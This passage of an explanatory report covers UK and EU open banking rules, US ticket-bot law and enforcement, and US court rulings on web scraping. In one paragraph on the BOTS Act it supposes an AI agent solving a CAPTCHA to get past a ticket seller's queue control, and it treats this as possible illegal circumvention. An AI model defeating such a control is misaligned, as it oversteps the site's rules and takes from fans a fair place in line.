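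Open banking payments in the UK have grown faster than the number of users, rising 53% in 2025 according to Payment Expert. *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the total since launch had passed one billion by late July 2026, with 40.16 million payments in June alone. At the June rate, open banking still accounts for only about 1% of the roughly 50 billion payments that people and businesses in the UK make each year.

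The interfaces now work well. Lagonsin gives an average response time of 349 milliseconds and availability of 99.80% for June 2026, or about an hour and a half of downtime. Traffic reached 2.81 billion API calls. Open Banking Limited counted 2.04 billion calls in July 2025, about 135 for every connection, or a little over four a day. Few people check their bank balance that often, so apps refreshing automatically probably account for much of the traffic, as JPMorgan says they do in the US.

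PSD2 and the CMA's order both took effect in January 2018, so their effects are hard to separate. But the UK had a single standard, a named group of banks that had to use it and an organisation responsible for making it work. The rest of Europe had the same legal right but none of these, and its intermediaries were still reporting obstacles years later.

### The replacement for PSD2

In June 2023 the Commission proposed replacing PSD2, and on 27 November 2025 Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, announced a provisional deal, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). A new directive, PSD3, will cover licensing. The access rules will move into a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state and so leave less room for national variation.

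The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament still has to hold its second reading, and the chair of its economic committee has said she would recommend accepting the text unamended. Sartor and Orban (2026) projected in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* that companies would have to comply in the first half of 2028. They assumed publication in the second half of 2026, so the compliance date may slip.

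**Interfaces.** Under the compromise text, nearly every bank with online payment accounts must offer a dedicated interface, and intermediaries must use it. Intermediaries lose their general right to fall back on the customer website, although the text allows "another safe and efficient interface" in exceptional cases. Reading accounts without identifying oneself should "never be performed". Banks must publish quarterly figures on their interface's performance alongside that of their website, and regulators must ensure that banks remove any forbidden obstacle immediately.

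Intermediaries are giving up a fallback they could use without anyone's help in exchange for stronger enforcement. Whether that is a good trade depends on the national regulators, whose inconsistency was one reason for the reform.

A bank may block a licensed intermediary only for justified and documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. General concern about fraud or privacy is not enough. The bank must tell the customer why, normally before blocking access, and report the incident to its regulator immediately. Any fraud checks must apply equally to the bank's own payment services, which makes it harder for the bank to use security as an excuse to favour its own products.

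Each bank has to provide a dashboard showing which companies have access, to which account, for what purpose and on which dates they used it. Customers can withdraw a permission there, and the company must then stop using the data and delete it unless the customer chooses otherwise. In the US, by contrast, deleting an app may not stop the company from receiving data. The bank may not use the dashboard to nudge customers into withdrawing permission.

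Access to the data and functions that the regulation requires stays free and needs no contract. Banks may charge for anything beyond that through what the industry calls premium APIs. The regulation's example is variable recurring payments, which let a company collect changing amounts from a customer up to a limit the customer has agreed to. The line between required and premium functions will matter because banks have a financial reason to classify each new feature as premium.

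The UK, now outside the EU, is changing its rules separately. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create "smart data" schemes that would give customers similar rights over data held by other kinds of business, such as energy or telecoms companies. The Act leaves the details of interfaces and charges to later regulations for each scheme, which can let an authorised company take actions for a customer as well as read data. In banking, the industry is designing a permanent successor to the current arrangements, and the group doing that work appointed an independent chair in September 2026, according to Open Banking Limited.

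### The banks' case against free access

European banks have long argued that the law makes them build infrastructure for other companies without compensation. A bank has to write the interface, document it, run a test version, support the intermediaries that connect, and keep the interface as reliable as its own website. Soon it will have to add the dashboard. The companies that benefit may use the data to win away the bank's borrowers or to move payments off its cards. In the UK, the nine banks also pay for the standards body.

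Their best argument is that a business has little reason to do something well if it can't charge for it, and will tend to build the cheapest version that satisfies the regulator. The long history of obstacles fits that prediction. A fee would give banks a reason to want intermediaries as customers.

The UK figures are evidence against the banks' claim that only charging for access can produce good interfaces. The nine banks there also provide the required access free, and their interfaces are now fast and almost always available. Enforcement and a common standard seem to have achieved this, though the banks, and ultimately their customers, paid for it.

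The Council of the European Union's text defends free access on the ground that services have developed without a charge, so introducing one could seriously damage competition and innovation. That disruption does not show that free access is fair to banks. A stronger argument is the risk, already familiar from the US, that a bank could price a competitor out. A capped fee based on cost would address both that risk and fairness to banks, but regulators would then have to work out what an API call costs.

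### Europe and the US compared

A licensed European intermediary pays the bank nothing for basic access, while US aggregators now pay JPMorgan. The European company must also pay for a licence and certificates, which US federal law does not require. That expense probably matters little to a firm of Plaid's size and more to a start-up, although a start-up can buy its connections from a licensed aggregator.

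Europe's legal right of access applies to banks of almost any size, whereas US contracts have mainly brought the larger banks onto APIs. But the European right covers only payment accounts. The new regulation's definition excludes savings accounts that cannot send money to other people, as well as investments. A US aggregator that scrapes can show a customer all of these, with the risks that scraping brings.

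User numbers give the European model limited support, because Americans took up these services in similar proportions without a working legal right. The Congressional Research Service's figure of at least 100 million Americans is somewhat more than a third of US adults. The UK figure is nearly a third, and it counts some people twice. The two estimates measure different things, and the American one includes people who handed over their passwords. The law seems to have had more effect on how the connection works, and on who can cut it off, than on how many people wanted to connect.

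Whether the EU or the US moved faster is harder to judge. JPMorgan and Intuit signed their API contract in 2017, before PSD2's access rules applied anywhere, but each US contract covered only the companies that signed it. The EU took from 2015 to 2019 to put its rules into legal effect and needed several more years to get them working in practice. The law replacing PSD2 will have taken about five years from proposal to compliance if the 2028 date holds. The US Congress passed Section 1033 in 2010, and no bank has yet had to comply with a rule under it.

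### Where AI agents fit

The open-banking articles of the new regulation contain no special rule for AI agents, so an agent provider would need its own licence, or a connection through a licensed company, to read payment accounts through a bank's interface. It would then have the same right of access as any budgeting app, and the same duty to use the data only for the customer's purpose.

Payments are harder to delegate than account checks. When a customer pays online, the technical rules generally tie the customer's authentication to a particular amount and payee, so a thief cannot reuse it for another purchase. An agent can choose a product and fill in the order, but the customer will normally have to approve the final payment. Small sums, trusted payees and repeated payments can be exempt.

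A shop might try to avoid this step by labelling the agent's purchase a merchant-initiated transaction, the category for payments that the seller triggers, such as a monthly bill. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the label does not fit under the Council's text, because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The customer has also typically authorised the agent, whereas the definition requires a mandate to the seller. Berryman thinks a customer could still give the shop itself a standing mandate, with strong authentication at the start if the customer sets it up remotely. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that is not yet law, but it follows the wording closely.

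Regulators are only starting to address the use of AI agents in finance. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, says in *Agentic Payments* (2026) that payments by AI agents have a small market share so far and that liability for them is unclear. The law firm Osborne Clarke considers such payments permissible in Europe but says the difficulty is how to delegate authority under the existing rules. In October the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

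An agent running in the customer's own browser fits these categories least well. Once the customer has logged in to the bank's website, the agent could read the balance from the page without using the dedicated interface. If that counts as an account information service, the provider needs a licence and has to identify itself to the bank. If it counts as the customer using their own account with better software, the access rules for intermediaries do not apply.

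## What did the law against ticket bots achieve?

US law against ticket bots has cost a few brokers money, but there is little evidence that it made popular tickets easier to buy. Congress passed the main statute in 2016, after ticket sellers and prosecutors had spent about ten years fighting bots with contract, copyright and anti-hacking law. Since 2025 the federal government has also accused the largest ticket seller of profiting from brokers that the company was supposed to keep out.

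Unlike a budgeting app, a ticket broker's bot does not act for a customer, and every seat it takes is one that a fan can't have.

### Why bots win

A hall has a fixed number of seats, so the seller can't add more when demand is high. Artists often charge less than the most eager fans would pay, which lets whoever buys first resell at a profit. Investigators for New York's attorney general found that brokers resold tickets at an average of 49% above face value, and sometimes at more than ten times face value, according to CBS News.

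Most big ticket sales open at an announced time and serve buyers in order of arrival, which rewards speed. A person has to pick seats, pass a CAPTCHA and enter card details. Software can do all of this much faster and can make hundreds of attempts at once.

Ticket sellers try to counter this by limiting how many tickets each customer may buy. But a website can only count accounts, payment cards, phone numbers and network addresses, so a broker who collects enough of these looks like many separate fans.

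The New York investigation, published in January 2016, found that one broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute of their going on sale in December 2014, Global News reported. The seller claimed to enforce a four-ticket limit, under which buying that many would take 253 separate purchases. By the end of the day, this broker and one other held 15,000 tickets to the band's North American shows.

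Bots were only part of the reason fans missed out. On average, about 46% of tickets were reserved for the general public, according to Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016). The rest went to industry insiders and to presales for groups such as holders of a particular credit card, and a law against bots could not change that.

### Suing the toolmaker

In 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG Technologies, which supplied brokers with software for buying tickets on Ticketmaster's site. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2007) describes the evidence. RMG's software ran automated searchers, which the company called "workers", that looked for seats matching a broker's criteria and alerted the broker when they found some. One client testified that he sometimes ran more than a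 hundred workers at once. Ticketmaster traced about 24,000 tickets to him over several years, and it traced more than 600,000 ticket requests in a single day to another client.

RMG replied that its product was a type of web browser, because a person had to operate it. It argued that every browser automates something, so Ticketmaster's ban on any "automated device" had no clear meaning. Judge Audrey Collins called this claim "specious". A person might set the program up, but it then sent several requests per second by itself, which nobody could do by hand. She added that using the software would have broken the terms of use even without the ban on automation, since they also prohibited more than one request every three seconds.

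The judge found that Ticketmaster would probably win on three legal theories. The simplest was breach of contract, because RMG had accepted the site's terms by using it.

The copyright theory was more strained. A computer that displays a web page makes a temporary copy of it, and Ticketmaster's terms permitted those copies only for personal use that followed its rules. A visitor who broke the rules was therefore making unlicensed copies and so infringing copyright. RMG was liable for its own visits and for encouraging its clients' visits.

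Ticketmaster's remaining successful claim came under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans the sale of tools designed to get around technical protections on copyrighted works. The judge accepted that a CAPTCHA was such a protection, because users had to pass it to reach Ticketmaster's copyrighted purchase pages.

The CFAA claim did not support the injunction. The judge thought RMG had probably gained unauthorised access, but Ticketmaster had not shown that at least $5,000 of its losses came from RMG.

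RMG also argued that bots did not harm Ticketmaster, because it received the same price and fees whoever bought the tickets. The judge replied that Ticketmaster was losing the public's goodwill, citing complaints from fans, some of whom suspected it of colluding with brokers. She barred RMG from making or distributing tools to get past the site's protections. According to the law firm Proskauer, RMG later lost by default, and the court awarded Ticketmaster $18.2 million. RMG had stopped contesting the case, so no trial tested the judge's reasoning.

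In *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that Ticketmaster needed legal help because it had not designed a sale that was hard to game. He was also suspicious of the company's incentives in policing brokers.

### The Wiseguys prosecution

In March 2010 federal prosecutors in New Jersey announced criminal charges against four men who ran Wiseguy Tickets. The men allegedly made more than $25 million from over 1.5 million tickets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010). Programmers in Bulgaria helped them build a network of computers that posed as individual visitors and solved CAPTCHAs faster than people could. For one Bruce Springsteen concert the company obtained nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

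Prosecutors relied on two main theories, wire fraud and unauthorised access under the CFAA. Wire fraud means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. Prosecutors alleged that Wiseguys had done this by using fake names, internet domains and email addresses to pose as ordinary buyers.

The EFF and a group of academics asked the judge to dismiss the indictment. Buying tickets by automated means breached Ticketmaster's terms of service, and they argued that if such a breach counted as unauthorised access, any website could decide what is a crime by rewriting its terms. That is a serious objection to a charge based only on terms of service, but a weaker one to this indictment, which also described the defendants defeating technical barriers. Three of the men pleaded guilty later that year and received probation, so no appeals court ruled on the theory. Other courts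 later faced the same question about the CFAA in web scraping disputes.

The columnist Paul Mulshine asked why the operators of Wiseguys were indicted while TicketsNow, a resale site owned by Ticketmaster, sold similar tickets. Pollstar's *A Crime Defined* (2010) reported that he saw no difference between the two from the consumer's point of view. The legal distinction was clear enough, because prosecutors had charged the men with evading the sellers' controls, not with reselling. But his question pointed to a conflict of interest that federal regulators took up 15 years later.

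### What the BOTS Act prohibits

The U.S. Congress' *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), known as the BOTS Act, meant the government no longer had to rely on copyright and anti-hacking law to pursue ticket bots. It made it illegal to circumvent ticket sellers' security controls or to sell tickets obtained that way.

Circumvention means getting around a security measure or other technological control on a website or online service. The control must be one that the ticket seller uses to enforce a posted purchase limit or to protect its posted rules on the order of purchase, such as a queue. Anyone can commit the offence, with or without a bot.

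The resale offence applies to anyone who sells, or offers to sell, a ticket obtained that way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or "knew or should have known" how the ticket was acquired. A reseller therefore can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs.

The act covers public concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It exempts software for investigating violations and for security research.

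The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the act and can seek civil penalties. State attorneys general can sue to obtain an injunction or compensation for their residents. The act gives fans and ticket sellers no right to sue.

Despite its name, the act does not ban buying tickets with a bot. Using a program to buy two seats does not violate it if the site has no relevant control or the program does not get around one. New York's ticket-bot law, *N.Y. Arts and Cultural Affairs Law Section 25.24*, similarly covers software that bypasses a seller's controls "on its own or with human assistance".

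Suppose a fan asks an AI agent to buy two seats, which is within the site's limit, and the agent solves a CAPTCHA meant to keep programs out of the queue. The agent has arguably circumvented a control that protects the order of purchase, which the law also prohibits, even though it bought no more than a person could have. The FTC's cases against brokers don't settle whether this is a violation, because they have all involved buying in bulk.

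A ticket seller's contract can be stricter than the act. Ticketmaster's 2007 terms banned "any robot, spider or other automated device, process, or means" of access, which is broad enough to cover an agent buying a single ticket. If a court followed the reasoning in the RMG case, a company whose agent solved CAPTCHAs on such a site could also face a copyright claim. That reasoning has less authority because the case ended in a default judgment rather than a contested ruling.

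### Eight years, one round of cases

The FTC brought its first BOTS Act cases in January 2021, more than four years after the act became law. It accused three brokers of buying more than 150,000 tickets, and they agreed to pay $3.7 million in total (Robertson, *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*). That is less than $25 a ticket. One of the three, Just In Time Tickets, was also among six ticket sellers that agreed in 2016 to pay New York $2.7 million and stop using bots (Morris, 2016).

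Those were the agency's only BOTS Act cases until 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). On 31 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on ticketing, directed at the attorney general and the FTC, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticketmaster, Alleging Illegal Coordination With Brokers and Bait-and-Switch Pricing*.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. The FTC alleges that the company spent nearly $57 million on at least 379,776 Ticketmaster tickets in just over a year, then resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets.

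The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group, a ticket broker, posed as many different buyers. Ticketmaster checked whether purchases came from verifiable accounts with their own cards and network addresses, and it sometimes sent a code to the buyer's phone. According to the FTC, the broker bought other people's accounts and created fake ones, obtained thousands of card numbers and disguised its network addresses. It allegedly used SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone SIM cards at once, to receive the codes.

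The company argued that the act did not apply because it had not used bots. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland rejected that argument and let the case go ahead. He held that the act "unambiguously applies to 'any person'", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* (2026). The company had also argued that Ticketmaster had known of its conduct and approved it since at least 2018. The company has an incentive to claim this because it faces penalties, but the FTC says something similar about Ticketmaster in another case.

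The FTC settled with Elite Events, a Georgia broker, in the summer of 2026. The FTC alleged that Elite hired hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets. They used accounts in false names or employees' names, and browsers that let one person run several separate sessions. For a Metallica concert with a six-ticket limit, they used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets. The company paid $50 to $270 for each ticket and resold them for $100 to $400.

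The settlement set a penalty of more than $10.7 million but suspended all except $300,000 because Elite and its owners could not pay the rest. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Elite allegedly acquired more than 100,000 tickets from July 2022 onwards, which would make the payment less than $3 a ticket. The order may restrain the owners more than the payment does, because it permanently bars them from evading purchase limits and from paying for tickets with cards or accounts in anyone else's name.

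### The case against Ticketmaster

On 18 September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, the concert promoter Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster helped the brokers it told the public it was fighting. They separately allege that it hid fees until the end of checkout.

The alleged motive is fee revenue. Ticketmaster collects fees once when a fan buys a ticket and goes to the show, but it can collect them three times when a broker buys the ticket and resells it on Ticketmaster's own resale platform: from the broker at purchase, from the broker again at resale, and from the fan who buys it. The FTC calls this a "triple dip" in its complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster sued by FTC*. Houghton (2026) reports in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* that the FTC puts the company's resale fees from 2019 to 2024 at $3.7 billion.

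In 2007, RMG claimed that Ticketmaster earned the same amount no matter who bought the tickets. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster now earns more when a broker buys them.

The FTC quotes internal documents as evidence that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding ticket limits. In one email, a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to these brokers. An internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Ticketmaster also supplied brokers with TradeDesk, software that gathers tickets bought through many accounts onto one screen for resale. The FTC says that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided not to use an outside service to verify buyers' identities because it was "too effective".

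Identity checks slow down ordinary buyers and put some of them off, so the company could have had an innocent reason to reject them. "Too effective" is a strange way to describe that problem. But the FTC chose these quotations, and the company has not yet answered them at a trial.

Live Nation and Ticketmaster say that the BOTS Act protects ticket sellers and does not punish them. In their October 2026 answer to the FTC's suit, they accused the agency of trying to "flip the Act on its head" (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Ticketmaster says it has invested more than $1 billion since 2010 in countering scalpers and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025.

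Their most substantial argument is about incentives. Under the act, a ticket seller can be liable only if somebody evades a control, so a seller with no purchase limits or defences can't be liable. They argue that if sellers become liable whenever a broker beats their controls, they will be tempted to drop the controls or close their resale platforms.

That is true of sellers with no controls, but not quite of the FTC's case against Ticketmaster. Ticketmaster would not be liable just because a broker beat its controls. Under the resale offence, the FTC must also show that Ticketmaster sold or offered the ticket and knew, or should have known, how the broker got it. A ticket seller that kept its limits and refused resale listings from brokers it knew to be cheating would face little risk of liability.

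The case may therefore depend on what counts as selling and how specific the knowledge must be. Godoy (2026) reported in *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case* that Ticketmaster says the act applies to resellers, not platforms. Live Nation also argued in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the FTC had not shown that Ticketmaster should have known about any particular ticket. The FTC's answer is that Ticketmaster can see through TradeDesk which brokers use hundreds or thousands of accounts. Knowing that a broker routinely cheats is close to knowing that a given ticket was obtained by cheating, but the company's lawyers are relying on the difference.

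The judge refused to dismiss the suit on 28 September 2026. Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, explains that the ruling moved the case into discovery, in which the company must hand over internal records. On 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out 10 of the company's 12 remaining defences. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has asked for October 2028.

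Ticketmaster's incentives matter more because fans who think it is lax on brokers usually can't buy from someone else. The FTC estimates that it handles about 80% or more of primary ticketing at major concert venues. In April 2026 a jury in a separate case, brought by 33 states and Washington, D.C., found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised that market. Live Nation is contesting the verdict, and the states want the court to order it to sell Ticketmaster.

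### Did the act work?

Comparing brokers' share of tickets before and after 2016 would be the best way to measure the act's effect. Only ticket sellers have the records to estimate it, and the act doesn't require them to report anything.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Mitigating Automated Internet Networks for Event Ticketing Act* (2025), a report on a bill to strengthen the act, concluded that fans still had to compete with bots. Its main example was the November 2022 sale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, when Ticketmaster's site crashed despite a programme meant to screen out bots. But millions of real fans wanted those tickets, so the site might have crashed even without bots.

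Ticketmaster's figure of 260 million blocked attempts a day suggests that many people still think ticket bots are worth running. It is weaker evidence of how many brokers there are, because one RMG client sent more than 600,000 requests in a day in the 2000s, and at that rate fewer than 450 users could produce the total.

The act's weak results were probably due more to enforcement than to its wording. Its definition of circumvention was broad enough to cover fake accounts, SIM boxes and rooms full of hired buyers, which a ban on bots alone would have missed. But the FTC enforced the act in only one round of cases in its first eight years, and the settlements cost brokers less than $25 a ticket in 2021 and less than $3 a ticket in 2026. A broker could reasonably have treated the risk as a business expense. The act may still have deterred some people from starting, but that effect would not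 appear in a list of cases.

The bill in the Senate committee's report would make ticket sellers maintain controls, update them as threats change, and report any circumvention to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Sellers could then no longer avoid liability by having no controls, which is the gap Live Nation describes. The reports would also give the FTC information that it now has to get through investigations and lawsuits. Even this bill would not ban all automated buying, because its new offence of buying tickets with automated software applies only where the software circumvents a control.

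The committee approved the bill in April 2025. The Congressional Budget Office expected compliance to be cheap because much of the industry already has the controls the bill would require. Ticketmaster had controls throughout the period covered by the FTC's complaint, and the bill would not change its resale fees.

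## What did the courts decide about web scraping?

US courts have mostly declined to treat scraping public web pages as hacking. A scraper can still lose if it logs in after the site has refused it access, breaks a contract it agreed to, or gets past a technical barrier. Website owners first sued for trespass, then under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and more recently for breach of contract and for bypassing copyright protections. Most cases ended before an appeals court could give a final ruling.

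### Trespass

Trespass to chattels is an old claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property, such as a horse or a car. In 2000 eBay persuaded a federal judge in California that the claim could also protect its servers.

eBay's opponent was Bidder's Edge, a company of 22 people whose site let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. Judge Ronald Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, recounts how the two companies fell out. In 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge copy its listings for 90 days while they negotiated a licence, but they could not agree on the method. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a shopper searched for something. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually, which made its searches faster and let it alert shoppers to changes. JPMorgan and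 the account aggregators later argued over the same kind of automatic refreshing.

After the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 network addresses. Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, which relay requests so they seem to come from somewhere else. It was visiting eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay said this made up as much as 1.53% of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge said it was no more than 1.11%.

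eBay could not point to any extra cost or disruption that this traffic had caused. It compared the visits to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's shop. Whyte answered that the robots would have to be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and invisible to the rest. He nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, because if he refused, other aggregators would do the same and their combined traffic could slow or crash the site.

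Under that reasoning, Bidder's Edge was responsible for harm that other companies might cause later. It appealed, but it settled with eBay in 2001 before the appeals court ruled, and by then it had closed its site.

The California Supreme Court narrowed the trespass theory in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to thousands of its workers and evaded Intel's attempts to block them. The court ruled for him four to three. It held that a trespass claim over electronic messages requires damage to the computer system or interference with how it works, and that the time employees spent reading the emails did not count. The majority could accept the eBay ruling because Whyte had relied on the danger of overloaded servers.

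After *Hamidi*, a site owner suing for trespass in California needed evidence of real strain on its system, and a scraper that takes 1% of capacity seldom causes any. In 2024 a federal appeals court also declined to extend trespass to web pages themselves. A business had sued Google for displaying search results over its website, and the court held that copies of a website are not property that a trespass claim can protect, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Website Framing Claim as Preempted by Copyright* (2024). A site can still sue for trespass if scraping slows its servers, which heavy automated traffic from AI companies could do.

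### When a refusal makes access unlawful

The CFAA looked more promising to site owners, because it punishes unauthorised access even when the access does not harm the system. But the act does not define "authorization", so courts had to decide whether a site owner could make a visit illegal just by objecting to it.

In an early case, the travel company Explorica scraped its competitor EF's prices and undercut them. Fibbe, in *Screen-scraping and Harmful Cybertrespass After Intel*, explains that an appeals court upheld an injunction because Explorica had built its scraper with information that a former EF employee had promised to keep confidential. Most scrapers are built without such information, so the ruling did little to help other site owners.

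Craigslist, the classified advertising site, made a broader argument against 3Taps, a company that copied its ads and supplied them to other websites. Anyone could read the ads without logging in. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter telling it to stop and then blocked its network addresses, but 3Taps carried on through other addresses. In 2013 Judge Charles Breyer let the CFAA claim go ahead, holding that the owner of a public site can withdraw permission from a particular visitor, as Craigslist had done with its letter and blocks. 3Taps closed in 2015 under a settlement that required it to pay $1 million, which went to the EFF, a supporter of 3Taps' reading of the CFAA.

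*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the closest of these cases to the disputes over bank passwords and AI agents, because the intermediary had its users' permission. Users gave Power Ventures their Facebook logins so that its website could bring their social networks together on one page. In 2008 it ran a promotion that sent invitations through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses.

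The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power did not break the CFAA merely by breaching Facebook's terms of use. Power could at first reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough, but continuing after it received the letter was unauthorised access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* describes the rule as letting a platform revoke a third party's access even where users shared their credentials voluntarily. On remand, a trial judge ordered Power to pay about $80,000 and barred it from Facebook.

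The court illustrated this with a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and is thrown out of the bank for carrying a shotgun. He needs his friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building. The example shows why an owner may need a say over who comes in, but it is persuasive largely because the man is armed. A bank would look less reasonable if it turned away an unarmed visitor because he also worked for a competing bank, though under the Ninth Circuit's rule the reason for the refusal does not matter.

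The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court overturned his conviction. It reasoned that the "gates" to a system, or to part of it, are either up or down for a given person, and that someone who may enter does not violate the CFAA by doing so for an improper purpose. In a footnote, the court left open whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or written policy can too.

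Lower courts have since read the CFAA more narrowly. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) describes an August 2025 ruling by the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The court held that employees with legitimate access do not violate the act by breaking workplace computer policies unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking".

### hiQ won on hacking and lost on contract

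hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it. hiQ sued, and in 2017 a judge ordered LinkedIn to let it back in while the case went on.

The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019, then reconsidered after *Van Buren* and reached the same result in April 2022. It held that the CFAA probably does not forbid scraping a public website against the owner's wishes (Crocker, 2022, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*, EFF). Since anyone can open a public page without permission, LinkedIn could not revoke permission by sending a letter. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had put its data behind passwords. It also worried that letting a few companies decide who may collect data they show publicly could create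 "information monopolies that would disserve the public interest".

hiQ eventually lost the case, although this decision is widely known as the one that made scraping legal. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It had not been a functioning business for some time. The appeals court's reading of the CFAA is still binding in the western states, so a scraper there can avoid liability under that anti-hacking law and still be liable for breach of contract.

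### A browser extension and a free account

BrandTotal, an advertising research company, paid people to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements on their screens as they browsed. This let it collect data that Facebook shows only to logged-in users. Meta, Facebook's owner, sued in 2020.

In 2022 a federal trial judge in California held that BrandTotal's extension did not break the CFAA when it passively collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. According to Ropes & Gray, the judge reasoned that the extension was not "communicating with Meta's servers". BrandTotal still faced liability for pages its own systems had fetched from behind the login. The companies settled later that year, and BrandTotal accepted a permanent ban on scraping Facebook and Instagram.

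Ryanair's dispute with Booking.com raised a harder question about logins, because buyers need a Ryanair account to book but anyone can open one for free. Booking.com sold Ryanair flights without an agreement, using other companies to reach the airline's site. Ryanair sent letters telling Booking.com to stop, and sued in Delaware in 2020. *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Ryanair relied on the CFAA because Irish law governs its terms of use, which left it without an American contract claim.

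Judge William Bryson followed *hiQ* on the pages that anyone could see but treated the pages behind the login differently. Once Ryanair had refused access in writing, the CFAA could prohibit Booking.com from reaching information that any member of the public could see with a free account, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025). *Does the CFAA Help Airlines Control Their Distribution Channels?*, also on Goldman's blog, reports that he rejected Booking.com's argument that it could not be liable for access by companies working for it.

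In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the act and put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000, the statutory minimum for a civil claim. In *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2025) thought it impossible that the real loss matched the threshold to the cent, and blamed a confusing jury instruction. On 22 January 2025 Bryson overturned the verdict, writing that Ryanair had not proved "at least $5,000 of loss attributable to Booking.com" (quoted in Irish Legal News, *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*).

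The type of loss mattered as much as the amount. Bryson required technological harm, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion or repairing a system, so sales lost to a reseller would not count. Airlines object to resellers mainly for commercial reasons, and the CFAA does not compensate for commercial harm.

Ryanair appealed the loss finding. Booking.com asked the Third Circuit to rule instead that it had never violated the CFAA, and the Reporters Committee supported it, warning that the free-account rule would endanger journalists who scrape sites or use test accounts. The court never decided the question. On 26 August 2025 the companies announced that Booking.com and its sister site KAYAK could resell Ryanair tickets, and Ryanair confirmed that the deal ended all their litigation, according to Reuters' *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute*. The Third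 Circuit's ruling on workplace policies, issued the same day, suggests that Booking.com's argument might have done well there.

Booking.com, Lastminute and Kiwi now have direct access to Ryanair's fares under distribution agreements. Ryanair is still suing another travel agency, eDreams, in Ireland, where the High Court ruled in July 2026 that the Irish courts could hear the case (Corry, 2026, *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court*). Ryanair accuses eDreams of overcharging customers and says the agency can have direct access if it accepts the same transparency standards as the others.

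### How far a contract reaches

A site that sues a scraper for breach of contract has to show that the scraper agreed to the site's terms and that the terms forbid what the scraper did. It does not have to prove $5,000 of technological loss or that it had a password gate.

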